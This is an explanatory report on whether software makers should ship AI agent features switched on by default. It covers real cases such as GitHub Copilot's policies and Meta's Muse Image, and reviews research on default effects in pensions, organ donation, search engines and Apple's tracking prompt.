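# Governing default-on agentic features in everyday software

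## What default-on agentic features are and how they reach users

An agentic feature is a software feature that takes actions for the user, beyond producing text or suggestions. It might answer a message, book a table, buy a spare part or change files. Software makers now build these features into browsers, office suites, email programs and coding tools that people already use, and some are on by default.

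A default is the setting that applies to a user who does nothing. Under opt-in, the feature is off until the user switches it on. Under opt-out, also called default-on, it is on until the user switches it off. Under a required choice, the maker preselects no option, and no setting applies until the user picks one. A setup screen that offers "yes" and "no" and waits for an answer is a required choice. If "yes" is already ticked and the user only has to press "continue", the screen is opt-out, even though it looks like a question.

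Whether a maker may ship an agentic feature switched on depends on how much the default will influence users' choices, whether users have validly consented to the use of their data, whether the feature has authority to spend money and make contracts, and whether the interface manipulates people. Some actions may require users to opt in even if the feature is acceptable on all four counts.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, draws a similar line between acting and producing text. The forum offers the paper as a basis for debate, not as policy. The regulators define AI agents as increasingly autonomous services that can directly affect real-world environments. On this view, an agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting, and may end by making a payment. Searching the web is not enough, since many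 assistants do that. The definition is wider than ordinary usage because it also covers systems without a language model, even recommender systems. In March 2026 the regulators judged that most agents in use still needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

Many public disputes over "AI that turns itself on" concern features that are not agentic, such as those that generate pictures and summaries or record what a user does. These disputes are about privacy, clutter and control, and are less informative about what happens when software sends an email or pays a bill.

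### Four switches behind one word

"On" can refer to four different permissions:

- Installation: the feature is present on the device or in the account, and the user can reach it.
- Reading: the feature may take in the user's data, such as messages, files or the contents of the screen.
- Standing authority: someone has given permission once for a whole class of future actions, for example paying every bill from a known supplier.
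- Asking first: the feature must show a confirmation prompt, a request to approve one particular action before it takes that action.

Unlike the other three switches, asking first gives the user more control when the maker ships it on, so an objection to "default-on" doesn't apply to it.

In July, the code-hosting site GitHub (2026) released new connections for code review in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and turned two of them on by default. The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking an AI system to outside tools and data. GitHub limited every call that code review makes through them to reading, so a team that kept the defaults got a reviewer that could read more material but could not change anything through the connections.

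The setting that controls whether an agent asks before acting can have more than two options. In October GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in several Copilot programs. Before Copilot runs a command, opens a web address or accesses a location in the file system, a language model classifies the request. Requests it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the user has to approve the others. In the command-line version, a developer selects this mode from a menu that also offers manual approval and "allow all". So Copilot's functions can be on by default for an employer while each developer still has to choose to let it act with fewer approvals.

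The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. A model's judgment of what is "clearly safe" is a kind of threshold, but users cannot read it in advance as they could a list of permitted actions.

Makers can also combine separate controls into one. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot's chat on its website and mobile app with its cloud agent, which carries out coding tasks in the background, and put both under one policy. Administrators who want to allow the chat but not the agent can then no longer do so through separate policies. According to GitHub's documentation, however, an enterprise can still block the cloud agent for all users in its own code repositories.

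Default settings can also determine which company processes a customer's data, and these may be harder to change than the feature itself. Emiliabergstrom (2026), in *MC1269241*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, asked how to turn off Anthropic's models for agent mode in Excel and PowerPoint, which Microsoft had enabled by default in the EU. By this one user's reading of Microsoft's notice, the setting applied even where a customer had disabled Anthropic everywhere else, and the customer had to accept Anthropic's terms to refuse the service. The complaint was about which company processed the data and where, and would have been the same if agent mode had never made an edit.

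### Devices, updates and subscriptions

A new device gives its maker a natural moment to ask whether the owner wants a feature, because the owner is already working through setup screens. Microsoft at first planned to turn Recall on by default instead. It announced the feature in May 2024 for a new class of Windows laptops, on which Recall would save an image of the screen every few seconds and let the owner search the images later. Security researchers then showed that other programs could easily read the text Recall stored. On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced that setup would ask owners whether they wanted Recall, and that it would stay off unless they turned it on. Microsoft postponed the launch soon afterwards and did not release Recall generally until 2025. Recall records and retrieves information but takes no action for the user, so the whole argument was about whether it should read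 the user's data by default.

Updates reach far more people than new devices do, including people who were not looking for a new product. The security company Kaspersky lists several recent examples: Google activated its Gemini assistant for all Chrome users in the United States, Apple built Apple Intelligence into the latest versions of its operating systems, and Meta added an AI chat to WhatsApp. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, remarks that every update seems to bring new AI features and that many AI tools collect data on their users by default. Some makers put the off switches in one place, as Mozilla does with the AI controls in its Firefox browser.

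An online service can change without users installing anything, and a default can affect people who do not use the feature. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), people could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. The account owner received no notice. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) explains that the setting was on by default for public accounts, so anyone who objected had to find it and opt out.

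Meta withdrew the function on 10 July. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's Reuters report, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, listed a Hollywood union among the critics. In a statement reprinted in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), Meta said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content. But an opt-out gives control only to people who know it exists, and the people affected had no particular reason to know. The function generated images and took no action on anyone's behalf, but it let a person's default setting determine what strangers could do with that person's face. An agentic feature that writes to or about other people can raise the same problem. Later that month, NPR's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) treated the episode as part of the broader question of whether AI features should wait for users to choose them.

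A feature can also reach users through an existing subscription. The maker adds an assistant to the service, and the customer's next renewal covers both. Microsoft did this when it added Copilot to its consumer office plans, and Australia's competition regulator took the company to court over it.

### Workplaces

At work, an administrator often controls a program's settings for everyone who uses it. If the administrator does nothing, the maker's default applies, and employees may have a feature that nobody in the company chose.

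The dispute over Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, was about whether users could turn AI features off. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, reported on 6 July that, after a backlash, Microsoft would let Teams users turn off Copilot, Facilitator and Recap. These features mainly record and generate, since Facilitator takes notes during a meeting and Recap summarises it afterwards. A default-on feature is opt-out only once its users can switch it off.

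GitHub's change of October 2026 is the closest example, because some of the features it covers can take actions. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes it most fully. On 24 September, GitHub announced a general policy for new Copilot features, which would take effect on 22 October for organisations on its two business plans. The policy has three settings. "Enabled" makes current and future features available to users, "Disabled" withholds them until an administrator approves them, and a third setting leaves the decision to each organisation within an enterprise. The default is "Enabled", and from 22 October the policy would apply to any generally available feature that an administrator had not configured. GitHub kept administrators' existing explicit choices and left preview features as opt-in.

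On 25 October, GitHub still described the feature policy in its policy overview as due to become active "soon". Either the change came a few days late or GitHub was slow to update the page.

The policy works on the installation switch, making a function available to developers, who still have to use it. The functions differ a good deal. Code review writes comments on proposed changes, while the policy on MCP servers lets Copilot connect to tools and data outside the code. Convective, a consultancy that sells help with such settings, describes the MCP policy in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* as the setting with the most reach and says an organisation should never leave it to a default. It also advises companies without a review process for new AI features to choose "Disabled", since they can still turn functions on one at a time.

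In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault in its settings so that an organisation's Copilot policy would default to "Disabled" if its parent enterprise had left that policy unconfigured (GitHub, 2025). GitHub said it wanted to keep policies restricted until an administrator enabled or delegated them. By the following summer, it had reversed this approach for AI models. *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (GitHub, 2026) announced that new models would be on from 26 August unless administrators objected. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement stay off until someone enables them, whatever the general policy. GitHub therefore already considers a model's risk when it sets a default, and one of its criteria is how the supplier handles data.

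An employee may still have access to a GitHub Copilot feature that one administrator has turned off. When a person gets Copilot through several organisations in the same enterprise and their policy settings differ, GitHub usually applies the least restrictive setting, but when the access comes from separate enterprises, it almost always applies the most restrictive.

### Agents that people set up themselves

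Some of the most capable agents are opt-in. Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's personal agent, which shares the name Muse with the image generator, also requires an account. The broadcaster CNA reported in October that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up within a month and a half.

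Among these cases, users must set up the products that can take the widest range of actions, while the products that arrived switched on mostly generate content or record activity. GitHub's policy begins to narrow this difference.

People who choose to install an agent may never check what its default settings let it read, or let it do without asking. Kaspersky contrasts the features that large companies push out with OpenClaw, an agent that enthusiasts install on rented servers or their own spare computers. Although everyone who runs OpenClaw chose to, Kaspersky still describes the security problems of its default settings as massive.

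### The example assistant

None of the real cases combines an unrequested update with broad power to act, so this report uses an invented one, the example assistant. It is a feature of an imaginary email program, and its maker turns it on for a hypothetical 10 million users through a routine update. As shipped, it can read the whole mailbox, has standing authority for everything it does, and shows no confirmation prompts. One switch in the settings turns the whole feature off.

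It does four things, some of which involve more consequential actions than others. An action is consequential if it spends money, binds the user, discloses data, affects other people or is hard to undo.

| What the example assistant does (invented) | What follows if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Drafts replies | Text waits in the drafts folder, and nothing leaves the mailbox |
| Accepts meetings | Other people plan around the answer and learn when the user is free |
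| Cancels subscriptions | A service ends, and the old price or stored data may be gone for good |
| Pays invoices | Money leaves the user's account, possibly for a mistaken or fraudulent bill |

Drafting replies is not an agentic function under the definition above, because the user still decides whether to send them. If the assistant sent the replies itself, the function would become agentic and the risk would change. The DRCF gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and inadvertently shares passwords or confidential emails. The DRCF also warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once. A user of the example assistant could first learn of a payment from a bank statement.

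## How strongly a default decides what people do

The maker of the example assistant switched it on for 10 million people. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, and some will turn it off. The default settles the matter only for the rest. Researchers estimate the size of that group by comparing people who face an opt-out with similar people who face an opt-in, and the difference is the default effect:

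> default effect = share with the feature on under opt-out − share with the feature on under opt-in

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of users have the assistant on when it is on by default, and 20% have it on when it is off by default. The default effect is then 95 − 20 = 75 percentage points. If the assistant is on by default for 10 million users, 7.5 million have it on only because of the maker's choice, 2 million would have switched it on themselves, and 500,000 turn it off.

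The 7.5 million are passive users, who keep whichever setting is the default. This assumes that nobody rejects the assistant only because it was switched on by default. If some people do, the default effect equals the share of passive users minus the share of these contrarians. Both shares can change as people get round to deciding, so the result holds only for a given date. The formula counts settings and doesn't measure whether passive users are happy with theirs.

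### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) groups the usual explanations under three headings. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort (ease), because they take it as a recommendation (endorsement), or because they judge every alternative against it (endowment). Each explanation leads to different expectations about a software switch.

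The effort of changing a default is partly mechanical, such as finding the right menu, and partly mental. To decide properly about the example assistant, a user has to work out what it can read, how often it will make mistakes and whether the time saved is worth the risk. If the mechanical part matters most, a maker can weaken the default effect by putting the off switch in the first message about the feature, or strengthen it by making the switch hard to find. If the mental part matters most, an easy switch will help less, because the user still doesn't know whether to use it.

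Even a small effort can keep someone at a default for months if they are present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) presents a short model of this. In the model, *c* is the effort of changing the setting, *v* is the later benefit of changing it, and *β* is the weight the person gives to anything that is not immediate. For a present-biased person, *β* is below 1.

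- Changing the setting today is worth *βv* − *c*.
- Changing it later is worth *βv* − *βc*, as seen from today.

Waiting therefore always looks better, by (1 − *β*)*c*. With invented values of *c* = 10, *v* = 15 and *β* = 0.6, changing the setting today is worth −1 and changing it tomorrow is worth 3. The user plans to change it tomorrow, but the calculation is the same then. People who foresee this can guard against it, but those who expect to be more disciplined tomorrow keep putting it off.

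If people treat a default as a recommendation, its strength depends on who they think is recommending it. Users might assume that the maker knows the product and turned an assistant on because most people benefit. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The same default should then have a larger effect at a trusted company than at a distrusted one, and the effect should weaken if a maker admits it turned a feature on to raise its usage figures.

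The remaining explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Users who think of the assistant as something they already have will feel that they lose help by turning it off, while those who start without it may feel that they lose privacy or control by turning it on. When the feature arrives in an update, it isn't obvious which starting point people will use. Someone who has used the same mailbox for ten years may compare the assistant with the old mailbox, while a new customer has never seen the program without it. If loss aversion explains the default effect, the effect should be stronger among new customers and should grow among existing customers as they get used to the feature.

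### Pensions and organ donors

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay part of their salary into. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that switched from requiring new employees to sign up to enrolling them automatically unless they declined. Among people hired in the year after the change, 86% took part in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. The earlier group had more time to join, so the 37-percentage-point gap probably understates the effect of the default.

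The company also set a default contribution of 3% of salary, invested in a low-risk money market fund. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled employees kept both settings, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. A passive user of the example assistant would likewise accept all its default settings, including access to the entire mailbox and payments without a confirmation prompt.

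Madrian and Shea compared people hired at different times, so some other change at the company could explain their result, though it would have to be a large one. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, two behavioural scientists, ran a cleaner test on organ donation in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to become one. When the default was to be a donor, 82% remained one. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. People could change their answer with a single click, so the effort of switching can't explain much of the 40-point difference between the two defaults.

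Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four countries that required people to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven that presumed consent, between 86% and almost 100% had not objected. These figures are often used to teach about defaults, but they overstate what the law achieved, because presumed consent counts silence as agreement and so includes everyone who never thought about the question.

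The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent, 16% more than the 14.1 under explicit consent. According to *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the later evidence, presumed consent is one of many factors that affect donation rates, along with hospitals' capacity to recover organs.

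Relatives and doctors often prevent a registered donor's organs from being transplanted. The example assistant has standing authority to pay, so when it is turned on, it can pay without anyone approving each payment. The share of users who have this kind of agentic feature on therefore predicts what will happen better than the share of people registered as donors predicts transplants.

### A randomised default in Afghanistan

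Blumenstock and colleagues ran the most informative single experiment, because they assigned the default at random and then tested explanations for its effect. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which gave 949 employees a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set each employee's starting contribution at 0% or 5% of salary. A separate draw set Roshan's matching contribution at 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved over six months. Employees could change their contribution to anything from 0% to 10% by calling, visiting, emailing or texting the personnel department.

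After two months, starting at 5% had raised the share of employees who were saving by 40 points, from 28% to 68%. The effect was larger where the employer added less:

| Employer's addition to savings | Saving when the default was 0% | Saving when the default was 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

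Matching payments weakened the default effect but did not remove it. The company would have had to offer a 50% match, at a cost of about $88 per employee, to get as many savers as it did by changing the default.

Some people change a default even when its overall effect is large. Nearly half the employees changed their contribution at some point, most of them within the first three weeks. After two months, almost nobody else changed theirs on their own, and the researchers began trying to get the remaining employees to reconsider.

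The researchers had already ruled out most of the recommendation effect by holding the lottery openly, since a randomly drawn number isn't a recommendation. Only 6 of 472 employees chose the 5% rate, and most people who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. When asked why they had stayed at their default, no employees mentioned the employer. Implied advice therefore contributed little or nothing to the 40-point effect, but it might well add to the effect of a software maker's default.

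The effort of making the switch was an unlikely cause too, since it took only a phone call. People had not simply forgotten either. When the researchers texted 224 employees their current rate and the number to call, 6 switched. The researchers then offered 469 employees a consultation with a member of the personnel department, who would calculate their savings at different rates and could change their rate during the call. Of these employees, 54 switched, including 47 who had asked for help with the calculation. Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that the mental work of finding the right rate held people back, and that present bias led them to postpone it.

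The evidence for present bias is weaker than the evidence for the default effect. In a test with real money, employees who cared most about immediate rewards were more likely to stay at their default. The least patient tenth were about 9 percentage points more likely to stay than the most patient tenth, but this measure alone explained only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. Almost nine in ten of the people offered the consultation stayed where they were. The researchers also could not fully rule out a form of loss aversion in which employees adopt both their new savings and their new take-home pay as reference points as soon as they hear the lottery result.

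After the six months, Roshan stopped adding money and asked every employee to choose whether to go on saving. Among those who had never received a match, the gap between the two default groups shrank from 47 points to 16. Some of the gap remained, partly because saving had changed people's minds. Employees who had started at 5% were less likely to believe that they were too short of money to save. A software maker could similarly argue that people learn to value default-on features by using them. But the employees could withdraw their own contributions at any time, while a user who tries the example assistant may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster.

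The Afghan employees also knew more about their default than most software users do. They all attended an hour of training and received a card stating their rate. Inattention had little effect in the experiment, but it could matter much more when an update turns on a feature and mentions it in a list of changes.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering 73,675 people. They included only studies that compared an opt-out with an opt-in, as the formula above does. In the 38 sets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the average default effect was about 27 percentage points. Across all 58, the average difference between the two groups was 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a measure that lets researchers combine yes-or-no choices with amounts of money.

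The results varied widely. The opt-out clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 sets, had no clear effect in 10, and clearly reduced uptake in 2. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 27 points is therefore a poor forecast for any particular switch.

Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products or services and smaller ones on environmental decisions, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. Software choices are more like purchases, so defaults should affect them relatively strongly. Two coders also rated how far each study's design relied on each of the three explanations. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but not where switching was harder.

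That last result is compatible with the Afghan experiment, even though effort mattered most there. The coders had to guess the mechanism from a description of each study, and few of the studies made switching seriously difficult. Real institutions sometimes do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Mental effort is also hard to judge from the outside, because ticking a single box can still require a difficult decision.

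Time pressure may explain more of the spread. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White, Jiang and Albarracín reported four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a large advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. The Afghan employees had months and still kept their defaults, so the effect may depend on how long people actually spend deciding. Someone who opens an email program to answer a message is unlikely to spend much time on a settings notice.

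### Corrections for publication bias

Journals prefer studies that find an effect, and a small study can usually reach statistical significance only if its result happens to be large. An average of published studies therefore tends to exaggerate the effect. In 2022 this bias became the subject of a public dispute over "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. Defaults are one kind of nudge, along with reminders, labels and smaller plates.

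Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues analyzed more than 400 effects of nudges and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. They classed defaults as "decision structure" nudges, which, according to the summary *How well do nudges work*, were more effective than nudges that give information. The researchers detected publication bias, but they judged it moderate and made little allowance for it in most of their analysis.

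Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several models of how publication bias might have distorted the results, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) got a similar result by another method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, with a corrected average of −0.01 according to Replication Index's recent review of the dispute, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

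Neither figure is an estimate for defaults. Defaults belong to a class called decision structure, which also includes other changes, such as rearranging the options. For this class, Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.43. For a choice on which people are about evenly split, 0.12 corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points and 0.43 to roughly 21. In this analysis, the data were about equally consistent with no average effect and with some effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Their title fits nudges as a whole better than it fits this class.

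Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions at all. Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* and agreed that the differences between nudges were an important issue. Their original letter had already acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average effect was close to zero. Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large and consistent effects, but named defaults as one of the few exceptions.

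Estimates for defaults alone are higher but imprecise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an average of 0.58 from 14 effects, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection of studies for publication bias and found signs of the opposite problem, a shortage of studies with large effects. They suggested that researchers may not bother to publish results that confirm what everyone already believes. But they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do, so their analysis does not rule out exaggeration.

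Researchers can avoid publication bias by including every trial an organisation ran, published or not. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this for two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. In 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

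Very few of the government trials tested a default, so it would be wrong to shrink the 27-point average in the same proportion. But the comparison shows how much a published average can overstate the effect an organisation should expect when it uses a nudge on millions of people.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) published the most recent reanalysis in this dispute, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. They reached that conclusion after correcting for publication bias. Bartoš worked on both this analysis and the earlier one. The new analysis covers behavioural interventions as a group, in a field where Jachimowicz and colleagues had already found defaults to be weaker, so it provides little evidence about a switch in an email program.

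### How default effects fade

Defaults owe much of their reputation for changing behaviour to pensions, but pensions also show how much of a default's initial effect can disappear. One reason is that people who have to opt in catch up over time. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, shows that participation among employees who had to sign up themselves rose from about 25% in their first month to 80% by the twentieth. Even if every automatically enrolled colleague was saving by then, the default could have been raising participation by no more than 20 percentage points.

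In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied how much money employees kept, not only whether they enrolled, in nine American pension plans whose employers had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rises at set intervals unless the employee objects. Earlier estimates gave too little weight to what happens after enrolment. Employees often change jobs before they have earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave.

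With this behaviour included, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income and automatic escalation by 0.3%, according to Choi and colleagues. In *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, the estimated gain fell from 1.8% of income to 0.3% at firms that added escalation to an existing automatic plan, and from 3.5% to 0.8% at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and escalation together.

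Only 40% of employees with escalation as their default increased their contributions on the first scheduled date. Each increase further reduces take-home pay, which gives people a reason to opt out, and many did.

Much of the fading in pensions comes from people leaving jobs and spending their savings, which has no close equivalent in software. The catching-up does have one. If users gradually discover the example assistant and switch it on, the gap between opt-out and opt-in will narrow, and the maker could fairly say that the default had only brought forward what people would have done anyway. That defence is weaker for consequential actions, because turning the assistant off after three months doesn't reverse the invoices it paid or the subscriptions it cancelled in the meantime.

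### What a maker can expect from a new default

The corrections leave the size of the typical default effect uncertain, but some default effects are very large. The 40-point gap in the Afghan experiment had a standard error of 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and the employees were deciding about their own pay. The evidence does not support applying that number, or any average, to a different product.

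If the example assistant's default effect matched the 27-point average, 2.7 million of its 10 million users would have it on only because of the default. At 6 points, the low figure that follows from Maier and colleagues' correction, 600,000 people would still have an assistant that can spend their money and that they would not have switched on. The 75 points invented for the example is close to the maximum, because if 20% of users would opt in, the default effect cannot exceed 80 points.

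The assistant's default is more likely to have a large effect because users would struggle to predict how the assistant will behave, could take the maker's choice as advice, and would not have to decide anything on the day of the update. A mistaken payment would weaken the effect by giving the user an urgent reason to find the switch. The effect might therefore be greatest in the first weeks, before most users have seen the assistant make a mistake.

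A software maker can measure the effect of a default by running an experiment. Before a general release, it could ship the assistant switched on to one random group of users and switched off to another, tell both groups about it in the same way, and compare the shares that have it on after a week, a month and a year. If each group had 1,000 users, and 95% of the first group and 20% of the second had the assistant on, the default effect would be 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

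## What low opt-out rates in software show

A maker that switches a feature on for everybody has no opt-in group for comparison. It knows only how many people turned the feature off, and it may present a small number as approval. The maker of the example assistant could announce that 95% of users had kept it, even though passive users account for 75 of those 95 percentage points in the invented figures.

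Mozilla has published opt-out figures for Firefox. After users protested about its plans for AI in the browser, it added AI controls to the desktop version in February 2026. eWeek's *Firefox to Give Users Full Control Over AI Features* describes a single section of the settings menu where people can turn off individual AI features or all of them at once, and their choices last through later updates. In August, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reported in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off specific features.

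### Four readings of the Firefox figures

Numbers this low have at least four explanations, and a maker could collect data to separate them.

| Explanation | What the maker would find if it were true |
|---|---|
| Users are content | Few turn AI off even after a clear notice, and most choose "on" when they have to choose |
| Users have not noticed the features | Many people in a survey cannot say which AI features their browser has |
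| Users do not know about the switch | More people turn AI off in a random group that Mozilla tells about the switch |
| Switching is not worth the effort | Telling people where the switch is changes little, but putting the switch in the message changes more |

The published figures fit all four. The technology site The Next Web suggested that most people who had asked for the switch either did not follow through or found some features, such as translation, too useful to give up. Enzor-DeMeo also mentioned translation and added that users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI. Some people evidently judged the features one by one, but this describes only the few who opened the controls.

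Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey doesn't show whether people want AI features either, since someone can distrust AI companies and still want a page translated.

It is also unclear how many of Firefox's AI features were on by default. TechPlugged's *Firefox promises full AI kill switch after user backlash* reports that Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's relations with web developers, said before the release that they would all be opt-in. If a feature does nothing until someone clicks on it, people who dislike it can ignore it and have little reason to look for an off switch. Users can't ignore the example assistant this way, because it pays invoices even if they never open it. The 1% is therefore a poor guide to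 how many people would turn off software that acts unprompted.

A low switch-off rate means even less where people have no clear switch to use. When Mozilla announced its controls, Windows Central noted that neither Microsoft's Edge nor Google's Chrome had an obvious one-click way to disable AI throughout the browser. Microsoft has since begun testing a switch for the AI that runs on the user's device, but *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI* (Vivek, 2026) reported that it was unclear what the switch turned off.

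### Default search engines

Google is the default search engine in Chrome, and few Chrome users change it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to find out why. They recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop computer, had them install an extension that recorded which search engine they used, and followed 1,461 of them for two months. Chance decided which treatment each Google user received:

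- Active choice: the researchers asked which search engine people wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing.
- Default change: the researchers offered $10 to anyone who would make Bing the default for two days, and then left people alone. Of those offered the money, 81% accepted. Among them, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week and still 46% after two months.
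- Switch bonus: the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose a default. At the $10 payment, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing.

The active-choice result supports the view that people who keep a default are content with it. Nearly all the Google users kept their default when the researchers asked them to choose and removed the effort of switching. But 14% of default Bing users moved to Google when asked to choose, although that group had only 32 people.

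People in the default-change group had changed the setting themselves, so they knew that the switch existed and where to find it. Yet in a later survey of those who had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. If those answers hold for everyone who stayed, roughly a fifth of the people who took the $10 were still using Bing two months later because of forgetfulness or inertia. Using a model of all the treatments, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice.

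By the same model, making Bing the default on every browser would cost users an average of $73 a year, because many would stay with it despite strongly preferring Google. A software maker that looked only at opt-out rates would count those people as satisfied.

A required choice is also an imperfect measure of preferences. Hardly any Google users picked Bing before they had used it, but a third of those who spent two weeks with it chose to keep it. In the exit survey, two thirds of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected. People asked to choose an email assistant on the day of its release would also be guessing, and might overestimate or underestimate it.

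Allcott and colleagues suggest making the less familiar search engine the default for a while, then requiring users to choose. In their model, this would reduce Google's market share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off as before. This approach suits software that people can safely try, which excludes the example assistant.

The participants searched about 11 times a day, and the results reminded them each time which engine they were using. Software that works in the background gives fewer reminders, so inattention should matter at least as much there. The exact percentages are less likely to apply to other people, because the participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and all of them took surveys for money.

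### Apple's tracking prompt

Advertisers can track a person across different companies' apps using an identifier that Apple assigns to each device. Until April 2021, this tracking was opt-out, so iPhone owners who objected had to find a setting. Since then, an app may track people only if they agree in a prompt that has one button to allow tracking and another to refuse it. The prompt is a required choice for people who see it, and tracking is off for those who never do.

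Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the change using an advertising firm's records of about 30 billion advertising slots a day. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. The figures count advertisements, so heavy users weigh more than light ones. Kraft and colleagues compared the months before and after the change, so other factors could have contributed, but traffic from Android phones hardly changed over the same period.

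Before the prompt, 21% of Apple users, weighted in this way, had turned tracking off in their settings. An advertiser could have taken the other 79% for willing participants. A year later, 46% had blocked apps from even asking, and 64% of the people who did get the question refused. The final share follows from multiplying the steps, since 93% of users were adults, 54% of those allowed apps to ask, apps asked 93% of those, and 36% of the people asked agreed:

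> 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 17%

Most people who stayed silent under opt-out had therefore not been agreeing, at least not to the question as Apple worded it. Apple uses a different prompt when it asks permission to personalise advertisements in its own apps. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed the two prompts at random to 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain, and agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the version that Apple imposes on other companies.

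Published opt-in rates for the prompt also vary with the date and with which users are counted. Two weeks after the launch, TechRadar's *Barely any iPhone users have agreed to app tracking in iOS 14.5* reported that 13% of users worldwide had opted in. Figures from the analytics company Adjust rose from 16% in May 2021 to 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. By the second quarter of 2025, Adjust reported 35% among people who had seen the prompt. That year, IT Brief UK published figures from the rival firm AppsFlyer of 47% for Germany and just under 51% for France. A maker that quotes an opt-in or opt-out rate should state whom it counted.

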